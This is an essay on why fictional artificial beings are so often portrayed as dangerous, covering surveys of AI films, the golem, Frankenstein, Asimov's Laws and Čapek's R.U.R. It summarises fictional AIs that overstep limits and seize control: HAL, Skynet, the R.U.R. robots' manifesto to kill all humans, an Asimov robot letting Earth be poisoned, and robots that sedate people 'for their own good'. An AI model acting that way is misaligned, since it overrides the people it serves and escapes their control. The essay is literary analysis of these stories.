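# Why Fictional Artificial Beings Are So Often Dangerous, and Whether the Fear of AI Is a Fear of Human Nature

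## What the stories show, and how often the machine is a danger

People have told stories about artificial beings, meaning made creatures or machines that act on their own, for nearly three thousand years. In many of the most famous ones the being harms the people who made it. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the dread behind such stories the "Frankenstein complex": an unreasoning fear that made beings will turn on their makers. Discussions of that fear keep returning to a small cast:

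- The golem of Jewish folklore is a clay man whom words bring to life, and in some tales he breaks free of human control.
- Frankenstein's creature, in Mary Shelley's novel of 1818, is a living being that a scientist assembles from dead bodies.
- The robots of *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's Czech play of 1920 and the origin of the word "robot", are artificial workers who rebel and destroy their creators.
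- HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a spaceship's computer that kills members of its crew.
- Skynet, in the *Terminator* films (from 1984), is a military defence network that becomes aware of itself and makes war on humanity.
- Ava, in *Ex Machina* (2015), is a robot in the form of a young woman who turns on the man who built her.

The same tradition has many artificial beings that people have no reason to fear. Perhaps the oldest are in Homer's *Iliad*, where the lame god Hephaestus forges golden handmaidens who can think, speak and help him work. In *The automaton chronicles*, a short history of such machines, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2018) observe that the ancient stories mostly expressed simple hopes, for a servant who always obeys or a soldier who never tires. Even Talos, the bronze giant who threw boulders at ships off Crete, was guarding the island. Cave and Dihal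 think every robot rebel has a benevolent counterpart, such as C-3PO in *Star Wars*.

Why so many people imagine artificial beings as dangerous is a different question from whether these stories tell us anything about real machines, and answering the first does not settle the second. Suppose that tales of murderous robots descend entirely from memories of slave revolts. They would then be poor evidence about computers, since people would have told them however computers turned out, but it would not follow that computers are safe.

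Three AI terms matter for the question about real machines. A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a vast body of mostly human writing, and can then answer questions, hold a conversation or write code. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running programs or using websites. Agents are now usually built around a language model. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want.

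### Four hopes, each with its fear

Cave and Dihal also produced the most widely used classification of how people imagine intelligent machines. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorts their contents into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Fear | How one becomes the other |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine lets people live far longer | Inhumanity | In pursuit of a longer life, a person becomes more machine than human and loses their identity |
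| Ease: machines take over the drudgery | Obsolescence | People freed from work find that they have lost their jobs and their use |
| Gratification: machines supply pleasure and perfect company | Alienation | People come to prefer the machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising | The power turns on its owners |

Only the last of these fears is about killer robots. In the others, the machine may do exactly what people asked of it. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* (1816), the hero falls in love with Olimpia, finds out that she is an automaton, goes mad and eventually kills himself, but Olimpia does nothing to him. A reader who assumes that dark stories about AI are always about AI attacking people will miss a good part of the tradition.

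Cave and Dihal argue that control decides whether people feel hope or fear. The prospect of a machine that does all the work can please people who expect to direct it and share in the proceeds, while the same machine alarms people who expect neither. They call the hopes unstable because whatever would make a hope come true also makes the matching fear possible.

The instability is greatest between the hope of dominance and the fear of uprising. A weapon or guard that protects its owners against clever enemies must be clever itself and act without waiting for orders, which would also make it formidable if it changed sides. In *The automaton chronicles*, Cave and Dihal attribute this problem to a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". Dihal said more generally in a Cambridge lecture that the qualities a machine would need to fulfil our hopes would also let it choose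 not to.

That account fits the machines in fiction well, since they are usually asked to be servants, soldiers or lovers in the full human sense, but it is less clear that it applies to machines in general. A chess program plays far better than any person and cannot decline a game. How much independence a capable machine needs is partly an engineering question, which no survey of stories could settle.

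The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), produced with Cave and Dihal's research centre, describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles. It also found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* describes how researchers on the same project distinguish two ways of losing control. In some stories people cannot master a tool, and in others the tool acquires a will of its own and turns on them. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* is closer to the first kind, since humanity comes to depend on a vast automatic system, and worships it, until it breaks down. Skynet is the standard example of the second.

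There is also some evidence that ordinary people connect these hopes with fears. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal presented the eight ideas to a representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK, as separate statements in random order, without saying which were hopes. Two of the four supposed hopes worried more people than they excited. The statement for gratification described AI as the perfect friend, always there to listen, and it concerned 30% of respondents and excited 11%. For dominance, worded as a stronger military, the figures were 34% and 17%. Respondents seem to have reacted to the situations described rather than to the cheerful wording.

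Cave and colleagues also point out that people had heard of each hope about as often as the fear paired with it. Ease and obsolescence were almost level, at 53% and 55%, but dominance and uprising were not very close, at 30% and 44%. Similar recognition could also mean only that newspapers cover both sides of the same topic. The researchers acknowledge that their statement for obsolescence mistakenly mentioned relationships and socialising, which belonged under alienation. The survey therefore gives the scheme moderate support. The scheme is based on English-language Western works, and its creators do not claim that it describes what people imagine worldwide.

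### Counting the films and the books

A list of themes doesn't show how common each one is. Many commentators assume that hostile machines predominate. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced its report, discusses why Western narratives "predominantly show hyper-aggressive figures like the Terminator", while Japanese ones more often show a friend or a tool. Beth Singler, one of the Cambridge researchers, said that "the big problem with AI in fiction is dystopia". These were the impressions of people who knew the material well, and the report drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts, but it did not count hostile and friendly machines.

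In *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think* (May 2026), Andrew Maynard, who studies emerging technologies and their risks at Arizona State University, sorted 169 films in which AI is central to the plot into eight kinds of future. The films date from 1927 to 2026 and cover 31 countries and 21 languages. The largest group, 32%, shows a dystopia, a future substantially worse than the present in which AI causes or helps to cause the decline. Another 22% show what he calls continuation, in which the world stays as it is, with AI added to people's private lives. In 12%, things gradually improve. The dystopian share has fallen over the century. Among the five countries or regions he compared, the United States made the least dystopian films, and those from Britain and Japan were darker, which is the reverse of what the Royal Society's contrast would suggest.

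The 32% is a minimum for the share of bleak futures, because Maynard counts a film as a dystopia only if human beings are still the protagonists, suffering in a degraded world. Films in which machines defeat, displace or wipe out humanity go into a separate category, "supersession", though most people would call that the worst outcome, and it is the one Skynet is working towards. Supersession is one of five categories that share the remaining 34% of films, some of which are hopeful.

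The future a film depicts also doesn't tell us how its AI behaves. HAL kills astronauts, but life on Earth gets no worse. Maynard recorded separately whether each film presents its AI as a risk, a benefit, neutral or a mixture, and some films combine a dangerous AI with an unchanged world or a helpful AI with a ruined one.

He directed Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to do much of the compiling and charting, and he describes it as a "not-always-reliable research assistant". He says the categories are subjective and someone else might sort the films differently, though he did check how robust the results were. He does not yet consider the study to be of publication quality. Each film counts once, so a blockbuster weighs no more than an independent production that hardly anyone saw.

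*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the data newsletter Stat Significant, used a model to read the Wikipedia summaries of more than 24,000 films, pick out those with an AI character and classify that character's stance towards humanity. The AI was a villain about half the time, a share that has held steady for seventy years. That is well above 32%, but the two figures measure different things and can both be right. Relying on plot summaries probably also raises the villains' share a little, because a summary is more likely to leave out a helpful robot in the background than a computer that is trying to kill everyone.

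Other counts are harder to read as frequencies. For *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) collected 565 pages of synopses of 113 films and used software to group passages with similar vocabulary. They named the largest group, with 27% of the text that the software could classify, "antagonist", and the next, with 22%, "support". These are shares of text, not of films, and the typical words of the antagonist group include "door", "truck" and "pistol", so the software was detecting chases and gunfights. The *Terminator* series supplies much of the antagonist group and *Star Wars* much of the support group, so two long franchises heavily influence the result.

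Raquel Oliveira and Elmira Yadollahi examined 34 popular films and franchises with social robots, which interact with people face to face. They found that the robots tended to be either extremely sociable or violently destructive, with the sociable ones slightly more common. The focus on social robots presumably makes the sample friendlier, since it leaves out disembodied systems like Skynet.

The evidence so far concerns the screen, and the best evidence for books is from Japan. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with critics and a writer from the country's science fiction association to select 115 fictional AIs. Of these, 93 first appeared in novels, and nearly all came from Japan or the United States. Experts scored each AI on several traits, including friendliness to humans, on a scale from 0 to 1. The human-like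 characters averaged 0.84, and the AIs that run buildings or networks averaged 0.82, even though Skynet is one of them. Simple, inflexible machines averaged 0.58, and AIs in the form of vehicles or equipment, including HAL, averaged 0.56. Weighted by group size, the overall average is about 0.73.

So AIs in literature look friendlier than AIs in film, but an unknown part of the difference comes from the selection rules. The experts chose AIs for variety, influence and originality, and where several were alike they kept the earliest, so a hundred imitations of *R.U.R.* would count once. This is a sensible way to survey what writers have imagined, but it is a poor measure of what readers usually encounter.

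In none of these counts are dangerous machines a large majority. On screen, they seem to appear in between a third and a half of stories about AI, depending on whether one looks at the machine or at the world that results. That is often enough to need explaining, but any explanation must also leave room for the friendly half. A theory that people cannot help imagining made beings as enemies would therefore be too strong.

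The films that audiences actually see may well be darker than the full range that film-makers produce, but the evidence for this is thin. Valdivia Alonso (2026), in *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, connects the dystopian classics of live-action cinema with a pessimistic public picture of technology. He studied only nine films, each with at least 200,000 votes on the film database IMDb, and chose them as illustrations, so they cannot show how often the machine is dangerous in popular films. The British survey comes closer to measuring which ideas reach the public, since Cave and colleagues asked which of the eight ideas people had come across in the media or in conversation. Some 44% had heard that computers might become more powerful than us, and only 16% that AI might become the perfect friend. The most widely known idea, at 55%, was that machines might replace us in our jobs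 and our relationships, which could happen without any robot rebelling.

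## Stories as warnings against the pride of the maker

One long-standing explanation for the dangerous artificial being blames its maker's hubris, the pride that leads a person to overstep a limit. In stories, hubris ends in punishment. On this account, the maker acts without foresight or claims a power that belongs to the gods, and the creature's violence is the punishment, largely regardless of what sort of being it is.

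Several features of these stories support this explanation. Harm tends to reach the maker and the maker's household before it reaches strangers, as one would expect of a punishment. The plot has also survived as the material changed from clay to corpses to computers, and the maker's failing has stayed the same. The explanation even fits some of the friendly machines. Hephaestus has no trouble with his golden handmaidens because he is a god and does not overstep by giving metal the power of thought.

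The case rests mostly on Prometheus, the golem of Prague and Frankenstein, and the maker does something different wrong in each.

### Prometheus and the golem

Mary Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* "The Modern Prometheus". Editors at Marymount University summarise the myth in their notes to the novel. Prometheus, a Titan, tricked Zeus out of the meat of a sacrifice, and Zeus kept fire from humanity in return. Prometheus then smuggled fire to humans in a fennel stalk. Zeus tied him to a rock, where an eagle ate his liver, which grew back every day. In a less common version, Prometheus also made the first human beings.

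Prometheus disobeys Zeus to help others, and he can hardly have done so by oversight, since his name means "forethought". His brother Epimetheus, whose name means "afterthought" according to an essay on machines in fiction from Aberystwyth University, is the one who fails to think ahead. He accepts Pandora as a gift from Zeus despite Prometheus's warning, and she opens the vase that lets misery into the world. Zeus punishes Prometheus himself, and human beings never turn on him. The myth has a trespass and a penalty, but no reckless maker or hostile creature.

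The golem comes closer to the usual plot, but its story took centuries to develop that way. In the Jewish Virtual Library's encyclopedia article *Golem*, Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, traces the idea to a tale in the Talmud, the collection of rabbinic law and legend. A sage named Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zera, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to his dust. Nobody comes to harm, and the rabbis offer the episode as evidence that the righteous could create a world if they wished. Medieval mystics in Germany and France later made golems as a ritual, shaping a figure from untouched soil and walking around it while reciting combinations of letters. Scholem found no early source that mentions a practical use for these golems, which apparently marked the completion of the mystics' study. In one of the older legends, the golem peacefully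 warns its makers against idolatry and demands its own death.

Tales of golems that worked for their makers began to appear among German Jews in the 15th century. The first golem to become a threat belonged to Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, in Poland, who died in 1583. It grew every day, and the household had to stop it by rubbing out one letter of the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead, which left the word for "dead". Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, follows the story through its retellings. In a letter by the Christian poet Christoph Arnold, printed in 1674, the golem has grown so tall that it falls on the rabbi and crushes him when he tries to stop it. In the version told by Jacob Emden, a rabbi descended from Elijah, it only slaps him. In a Prague version of the 1840s, the rabbi escapes unharmed. The fatal version comes from an outsider describing what he took to be a Jewish custom, at a time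 when some Christian writers regarded golem-making as sorcery. How severely the maker suffers may depend on what the teller thinks of him, though these versions are too few to prove much.

Most people now associate the golem's creation with Judah Loew, a real rabbi of Prague who died in 1609, but the story became attached to him long after his death. Leiman (2002) points out in *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* that neither Loew nor any of his contemporaries or disciples mentioned a golem. He dated the first printed account to 1837, but Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, have since traced it to an 1834 novel by Seligmann Kohn, published sixteen years after *Frankenstein*. People probably told the story aloud before then, and Scholem thinks it moved from Chelm to Prague in the second half of the 18th century.

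The heroic golem, who defends Jews against the false charge that they ritually murdered Christians, is later still. He comes from a 1909 book by Yudl Rosenberg, a Warsaw rabbi who passed it off as the work of Loew's son-in-law. Leviant (2008), who translated the book, writes in *Golem Revival* that earlier golems did only domestic chores. That seems slightly too strong, because the Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem* summarizes an 1890 story by I. L. Peretz in which the golem protects the ghetto.

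The 1847 version of the golem legend, which was standard for about sixty years, shows most clearly what the rabbi does wrong. Gantt Gurley, who has studied the legend with Edan Dekel for more than two decades, explains in the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits* that the rabbi brings the clay to life with a slip of paper bearing the name of God. Writing that name is forbidden, and using it this way imitates divine creation. Gurley thinks the tale expresses a community's worry about one man having too much power.

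The golem's rampage, however, starts when the rabbi, who removes the paper before every Sabbath, forgets one week or comes too late. If he had removed it on time, his sin would have been just as great, but nobody would have been in danger. The golem has no plan and no grudge, so the episode resembles an industrial accident more than a rebellion. Overreach explains why the rabbi vows never to make another golem, but the damage comes from giving great strength to a thing that is safe only while someone keeps up a weekly routine.

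### Two readings of *Frankenstein*

Readers of *Frankenstein* disagree about what Victor Frankenstein did wrong. Many say his fault was to create life at all, and Victor often agrees. In the 1818 text (reproduced by Project Gutenberg), he asks his listener to learn from him "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge", and he remembers expecting that "a new species would bless me as its creator and source". Shelley encouraged this reading in her introduction to the 1831 edition, where she called any human attempt to mock the mechanism of the Creator "supremely frightful". The revised novel itself supports the reading less, though. According to the Marymount editors, Victor's own hubris is to blame in 1818, whereas in 1831 he is at the mercy of fate or chance.

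In *Love Your Monsters*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (2012) disagreed with this tradition, arguing that Victor's crime was that "he abandoned the creature to itself", not that he invented it. His main evidence is the creature's plea when it meets Victor on a glacier: "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." Latour contrasts Victor with the Christian God, who sent his son to redeem his creation when it went wrong rather than fleeing in horror. The essay is about environmental politics and does not discuss AI. Latour wanted environmentalists to stop repenting of technology and take on the endless work of looking after its consequences. The political theorist Langdon Winner had similarly read the novel in 1977 as a story about a man who runs from responsibility.

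It matters whether Victor Frankenstein's fault was creating life or deserting his creature, because the first reading implies that he should have left the work undone and the second that he should have stayed.

The order of events supports Latour's reading. Victor works for nearly two years, then runs out of the room when the creature opens an eye. He falls asleep, wakes to find the creature at his bedside with one hand stretched out, and runs again. When he comes back the next day and finds his rooms empty, he claps his hands for joy. He does not see the creature again for about two years. Meanwhile the creature sits in a forest, cold and weeping, and lives on berries. The first villagers he meets drive him off with stones. He hides beside a cottage and steals the family's food until he notices that they are going hungry, then gathers firewood for them at night. His first violence comes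 only after the family rejects him, when he burns down their empty cottage. He then saves a drowning girl, and a man shoots him. He vows "eternal hatred and vengeance to all mankind", but when he meets Victor's little brother William, he still hopes to bring the boy up as a friend. William screams and threatens him with the name of Frankenstein, and the creature strangles him.

Nearly all of this comes from the creature himself, who is asking Victor for a favour. Victor wonders whether the creature's promises are a "feint", and he has good reason to doubt the story, but at the time he largely accepts it. He even concedes that a maker owes his creature whatever happiness he can give.

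A more serious difficulty for Latour is that almost everyone who sees the creature recoils from him, including people who know nothing about Victor. A loving maker could have kept him company and perhaps helped him meet other people, but could not have changed his face. His appearance is a result of how Victor made him. The creature is eight feet tall because Victor found small parts "a great hindrance to my speed". Victor also worked in secret, cut himself off from his friends and never asked how the finished being would live. But misery doesn't explain everything the creature does. After killing William, he slips a portrait the boy was wearing into the dress of a passing woman so that she will take the blame.

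The opposing reading, that creating life was itself the disaster, has a worse problem. It is hard to explain on that reading why the creature is gentle for months and does no harm beyond stealing some food. The novel best supports a version of Latour's argument in which Frankenstein's neglect begins with his haste and secrecy in the workshop and becomes complete when he flees.

One later episode fits neither reading. The creature asks for a female companion and promises to leave Europe with her for good. Victor agrees and starts work, but then worries that she might not keep a bargain she never made and that the pair might have children. He destroys her while the creature watches, and the creature kills Victor's closest friend and then his bride. This is the one time Victor seriously weighs the consequences of making a living being, and it does him at least as much harm as his recklessness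 did.

In *Love Your Scapegoats*, Clive Hamilton, an Australian writer on climate and ethics, objects to Latour's use of the Frankenstein story, saying the plot would need rewriting to serve as a parable about environmentalism. In his version, Victor is the anxious assistant of the real creator, his chemistry professor, and flees while the professor is delighted with the result. Hamilton seems to mean that the people who recoil from a technology are seldom the people who built it. That is a fair complaint about Latour's politics, but it doesn't affect his account of Victor.

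### Asimov's reply

Isaac Asimov thought writers in this tradition mistook an engineering problem for a sin. In Robohub's *The original “I, Robot” had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), the roboticist Robin Murphy traces Asimov's phrase "Frankenstein complex" to his robot stories, where he used it in response to Eando Binder's 1939 story "I, Robot". In Binder's story, a robot named Adam Link comes across a copy of *Frankenstein* and realises why everyone is so cruel to him. Asimov's characters call this reaction to robots the "Frankenstein complex", and they say that built-in laws have given people the confidence to get over it. Asimov later used the phrase in essays too.

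His argument, which Aberystwyth University quotes at length, is that people have always made dangerous things and have always made them safer. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves. A robot is one more artefact, and building it is no more "a sacrilegious invasion of the domain of the Almighty" than building anything else. His own safety valve was the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first spelled out in the story "Runaround" in 1942:

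1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The Laws rule out revenge, the motive of Frankenstein's creature, but not error, as Asimov began to show in "Runaround", the story that introduced them. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) outlines the plot. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Speedy's designers gave the Third Law extra weight because he was expensive, and the Second Law affects him only weakly because the order was casual. There is danger near the selenium pool, so self-protection drives him back whenever he gets close, and the order draws him in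 again whenever he retreats. He ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two Laws balance, while the men's situation gets more dangerous. One of them finally walks out into the heat so that the First Law will override the other two, and Speedy rescues him.

Nobody in this story is proud. Protecting a costly machine was sensible, and people give orders every day without explaining their urgency. The danger comes from two reasonable rules that nobody had tested together in that place.

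In Asimov's *Robots and Empire* (1985), two robots reason their way to a "zeroth law" that outranks Asimov's original three laws of robotics and forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole or let it come to harm. The new law, which *Nautilus* calls "a doomsday clause", lets a robot sacrifice any individual when it judges that doing so protects humanity. One of the two robots then allows a plot to go ahead that will slowly make the Earth radioactive, because he judges that this will push people to settle the galaxy. The 2004 film *I, Robot* has a cruder version, in which a central computer sends robots into the streets to take control of a humanity it considers self-destructive.

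Asimov's stories show that replacing a guilty maker with a careful one is not enough to make the creature safe. They do not entirely refute his own view, though, because his robots mostly remain helpful and his engineers usually solve the problem by the end of the story. He also never thought that all fear of technology was unreasoning. In a 1981 essay he wrote that as human control over a machine decreases, the machine becomes frightening "in exact proportion". He added that people had always answered the evils of one invention with another, as the shield answered the spear, but that with the atomic bomb many people saw for the first time a possible evil that no good could outweigh.

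### The theme in recent work

In some of the best-known recent versions, the blame has moved back to the maker. When Guillermo del Toro presented his film of *Frankenstein* at the Venice festival in 2025, he said it was "not intended as a metaphor" for the dangers of AI, according to Eastern Mirror. Yet in an interview that Michigan Public (2025) published that October, he said he had wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of the "tech bros", and described Victor as "creating something without considering the consequences". The two remarks are compatible because his subject is the maker's character, and he has summed up his worry as "not artificial intelligence, but natural stupidity". He sympathises with the creature, which he calls his "patron saint" in Netflix Tudum's *Guillermo del Toro Explains His Adaptation of Frankenstein* (2025). The critic Michelle Santiago Cortes was unimpressed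 by the parallel with tech bros, remarking in *Guillermo del Toro's Stunted Techno-Sublime* that "every century has its arrogant tech bros".

Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters* applies Latour's reading to Elon Musk, who has called AI an existential threat while planning colonies on Mars, and compares this with Victor running away from his creation. *Nautilus* points to fiction that takes up the idea of care, such as Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which people have to raise artificial minds patiently, as parents raise children. The society in Frank Herbert's *Dune* has instead banned thinking machines altogether.

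The golem has also become a metaphor for computers, and Scholem helped to make it one. In 1965 he persuaded the Weizmann Institute in Israel to name a new computer Golem Aleph. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* includes his speech from the dedication, which he ended by telling the machine and its creator, at least partly in jest, to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". Gurley expects new golem-like legends to develop around AI and research on extending human life, because both raise the old worry about power without limits.

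### What pride explains, and what it leaves out

The hubris theory is strongest in explaining why makers suffer. An inventor's death by his own invention has a moral meaning that death by lightning doesn't have. The theory also explains why writers so often give the maker a warning that he ignores or a family that he neglects. But any maker whose creature kills someone will look arrogant in retrospect, and a theory that lets us call every unlucky maker proud explains little.

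Reading *Frankenstein* as a warning against pride also doesn't account well for the victims. William is a child, and both he and the woman blamed for his death are innocent. One can say that their deaths punish Victor, as the creature himself says of William's, but this only describes the creature's revenge and doesn't show that it was deserved.

Stories about careful makers fit the theory even less well. The engineers in "Runaround" nearly die because of a precaution. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots instructed to serve people and guard them from harm end up sedating or lobotomising them to make them happy. One could reply that the makers' hubris lies in believing they were careful enough. That may sometimes be true, but by that standard anyone who builds something powerful is guilty of hubris, however humble they are, and hubris is no longer a fault that a better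 person could avoid.

The largest gap in reading these stories as warnings against pride is that it explains why the maker is punished but not why the creature should do the punishing. Zeus punishes Prometheus directly, and the golem does its damage without wanting anything. Among these stories, only *Frankenstein* has a created being who hates his maker, and his reasons have more to do with how people have treated him than with Victor's offence against heaven. He offers Victor peace in exchange for a companion, and warns that if Victor refuses, he will not accept "the submission of abject slavery".

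## Slavery, class and conquest behind the robot revolt

Aristotle defended slavery, but he wrote in the *Politics* that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves and tools could obey or anticipate orders, as the self-moving tripods of Hephaestus do in Homer. Many stories about artificial beings begin with somebody making a creature to do the work of a slave or servant. On one influential account, the creature takes on the slave's grievances along with the work, and the robot uprising retells human revolts against masters. This would give the creature a motive, which the theory of the maker's pride does not.

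Writers were uneasy about artificial servants long before there were factories. The literary scholar Kevin LaGrandeur has studied the humanoid servants of early modern scientists, real and fictional, and finds a paradox in how their makers felt. They enjoyed having a servant that extended what they could do, but they also feared it would displace them, because a master who acts through a servant is no longer the only one acting.

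*The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave* (LaGrandeur, 2012) describes Silicon Valley experts wavering between "paranoia and joy" at the thought that computer networks might begin to organise themselves, depending on how controllable they thought such servants would be. LaGrandeur expected a truly intelligent artificial servant to come from the search for automated weapons, because the military paid for so much AI research. Instead, commercial companies have built the most capable systems. In the most famous robot story, too, a company sells robots as labour before governments arm them.

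### The revolt in *R.U.R.*

The English version of Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923) opens in a sales office. Harry Domin, general manager of a factory on a remote island, is dictating letters about orders for five thousand and fifteen thousand robots. A placard advertises them as the cheapest labour. The robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal. The factory mixes the flesh in vats and spins nerves and veins by the mile.

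Domin tells the company's history to a visitor, Helena Glory. Old Rossum, a scientist, wanted to make a man to prove that God was unnecessary, and his one attempt lived for three days. His successor, young Rossum, was an engineer who reasoned that the best worker is the one with the fewest needs, so he left out everything that did not contribute to work. When Helena says that her town council "engaged" robots to sweep the streets, Domin corrects her, saying the council bought them.

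Helena represents a Humanity League that wants to free the robots, an aim the managers find funny. They tell her that robots have no use for wages because nothing pleases them. When a robot occasionally throws down its work and gnashes its teeth, the managers treat this as a fault and send it to the stamping mill. Helena thinks the robot's behavior may be a kind of revolt.

Domin is not simply a villain, though. He admits that robots will put every worker out of a job, but expects that within ten years they will produce so much that goods will be almost free and no one will have to serve anyone else. Near the end he says he wanted to make all mankind an aristocracy, "nourished by millions of mechanical slaves". This is Aristotle's wish extended to make everyone a master.

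Ten years later, Helena is married to Domin and the plan has gone wrong. American workers rose up and smashed robots, and people gave the robots guns to fight back. Governments then bought robots as soldiers. Newspapers report that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, apparently on their commander's orders, and have fired on a crowd in Madrid. People have also stopped having children. Universities petition for fewer robots, but the company's shareholders refuse and governments want bigger armies.

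Then robots at Le Havre form an organisation and issue a manifesto. In it they declare themselves stronger and more intelligent than man, call man a parasite, and order robots everywhere to kill all human beings, preserve the factories and railways, and return to work. Before he grasps how far the revolt has spread, Domin plans to prevent another by opening a factory in each country, producing robots of different colours and languages who will hate one another. His plan resembles the divide-and-rule tactics of colonial governments.

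Robots surround the house, and the managers decide to trade the secret of robot manufacture for their lives. They then learn that Helena has burned the manuscript, hoping to close the factory. The business manager runs out with half a billion in banknotes and cheques to buy the robots off, but dies on an electrified railing. The robots kill everyone but Alquist, the builder. Their leader, Radius, spares him because "he works with his hands like the Robots".

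The victorious robots cannot make more of themselves, and their bodies last only about twenty years. They beg Alquist to rediscover the formula. When he asks why they destroyed mankind, Radius answers that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate, and adds, "Read history." Alquist fails to find the formula, but he meets two robots in love, each ready to die in the other's place, and sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

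Much in the play supports reading it as a slave revolt or a workers' revolution. In *Prove You're Not a Robot*, Bolton (2024) writes that the Czech word *robota* meant hard or unwilling work, including the days of labour that serfs owed their lords until the Austrian Empire abolished the system after 1848. Čapek credited the word "robot" to his brother Josef, and Bolton cautions that nobody can tell whether Josef had *robota* in mind. Better evidence is a book review from six months before the play appeared, in which Čapek described machines as "slaves of iron" that had made black and white slaves unnecessary.

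The revolt is harder to explain as a response to oppression. For years the robots are bought, worked and scrapped without objecting. Then Dr. Gall, the company's physiologist, secretly alters a few hundred of them at Helena's request, mainly by making them more irritable. She had hoped that robots who were more like people would not hate people. Domin replies that nobody can hate man more than man. The business manager disagrees with both. He says Gall altered perhaps one robot in a million, and he blames the sheer number of robots, which customers' demand drove up. The robot Radius asks for more than freedom: "I want to be master over people." So the robots are oppressed, but they do not resent it until a human gives them the capacity to.

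### What Čapek said the play meant

In his own comments, Čapek emphasised slavery less than later critics have. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, links the play to Čapek's horror at the mechanised killing of the First World War and quotes his explanation to the London *Saturday Review*: "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." Čapek called this "the comedy of science". He said old Rossum represented nineteenth-century scientific materialism, with its foolish wish to do away with God, while young Rossum represented the modern scientist, who treats experiment as a means to industrial production.

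Čapek's first British audience disagreed about what *R.U.R.* meant. At a public discussion reported in The Spectator (1923), the writer G. K. Chesterton took the play to be about industry and capitalism, while another speaker, Mr. Kenworthy, found lessons in it about the madness of war. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has since extended Chesterton's reading to fears of AI in general. Čapek thought the critics were paying too much attention to one of his devices. In a reply quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, he said he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots".

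The Czech novelist Ivan Klíma accepts Čapek's own account. In *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, he places the central conflict between Domin, who wants to remake the world all at once, and Alquist, who thinks it better to lay a single brick than to draw up grandiose plans. Many of Čapek's friends had adopted the slogans of revolutionary Russia, but Čapek did not believe that more violence could solve human problems after so much of it already. On this reading, the robots' revolution is another catastrophe that follows from a scheme for saving everybody, which brings the play close to a warning against pride.

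Čapek was plainly thinking about slavery when he wrote *R.U.R.* His remarks about the play do not settle its meaning, but they limit what it can prove. An Aberystwyth University essay suggests he most likely meant that treating people like machines turns them into machines. If so, the robots stand for people, and the play is better evidence of what a writer in 1920 feared from industry and politics than of what anyone feared from machines.

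### Enslaved minds

Some writers and engineers made the link between machines and slaves explicit. An essay in Glass Bead traces the robot revolt to nineteenth-century anxieties about reprisals by slaves. Its early examples include Herman Melville's story "The Bell-Tower", collected in a book in 1856, in which a mechanical bell-ringer kills the man who built it. Melville's epigraph compares the forces that man harnesses to black slaves who plot revenge while they serve. The essay also reproduces a 1931 photograph of the developer of a machine named Rastus Robot, "the mechanical negro".

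Kanta Dihal, one of the Cambridge researchers who classified the hopes and fears about AI, considers the moral implications in her chapter *Enslaved Minds*. People who lived in ease have usually done so because an exploited underclass did the work. Giving that work to machines raises no great ethical problem if the machines supply only muscle. But if human slaves were right to rebel, a machine with mental faculties might be right to do so too.

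Besides *R.U.R.*, Dihal examines Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels (2014–2016). In *Blade Runner*, manufactured people who work as slaves on other planets escape to Earth in search of longer lives. In Walton's novels, the goddess Athena founds the ideal city of Plato's *Republic* and staffs it with robots, some of which turn out to have minds. The citizens, who set out to build a just society, find that they have been keeping slaves. Dihal reads these stories alongside the history of slave revolts and argues that the stories offer a new way to think about the enslavement of human beings.

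In her examples, unlike the usual picture of the killer robot, the audience is meant to see that the machines have a legitimate grievance. The explanation from slavery works best for stories of this kind, including *Frankenstein*, where the creature's demands are reasonable for much of the book. It explains little about Skynet, which commands weapons and has never done drudge work, or about Speedy, Asimov's robot on Mercury, who endangers his masters while trying to obey them.

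Friendly robots are a further difficulty for the slavery explanation. If the memory of slavery can produce both loyal and rebellious robots, it does not explain why a given writer or period prefers one to the other. In *Star Wars*, Luke Skywalker's uncle buys C-3PO from scrap dealers, and the robot remains loyal to the family that owns him. C-3PO can plausibly be read as a master's fantasy of a contented servant, and Radius as the same master's fear of a rebellious one. This reading fits Cave and Dihal's view that each hope contains its fear.

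### The inferior race

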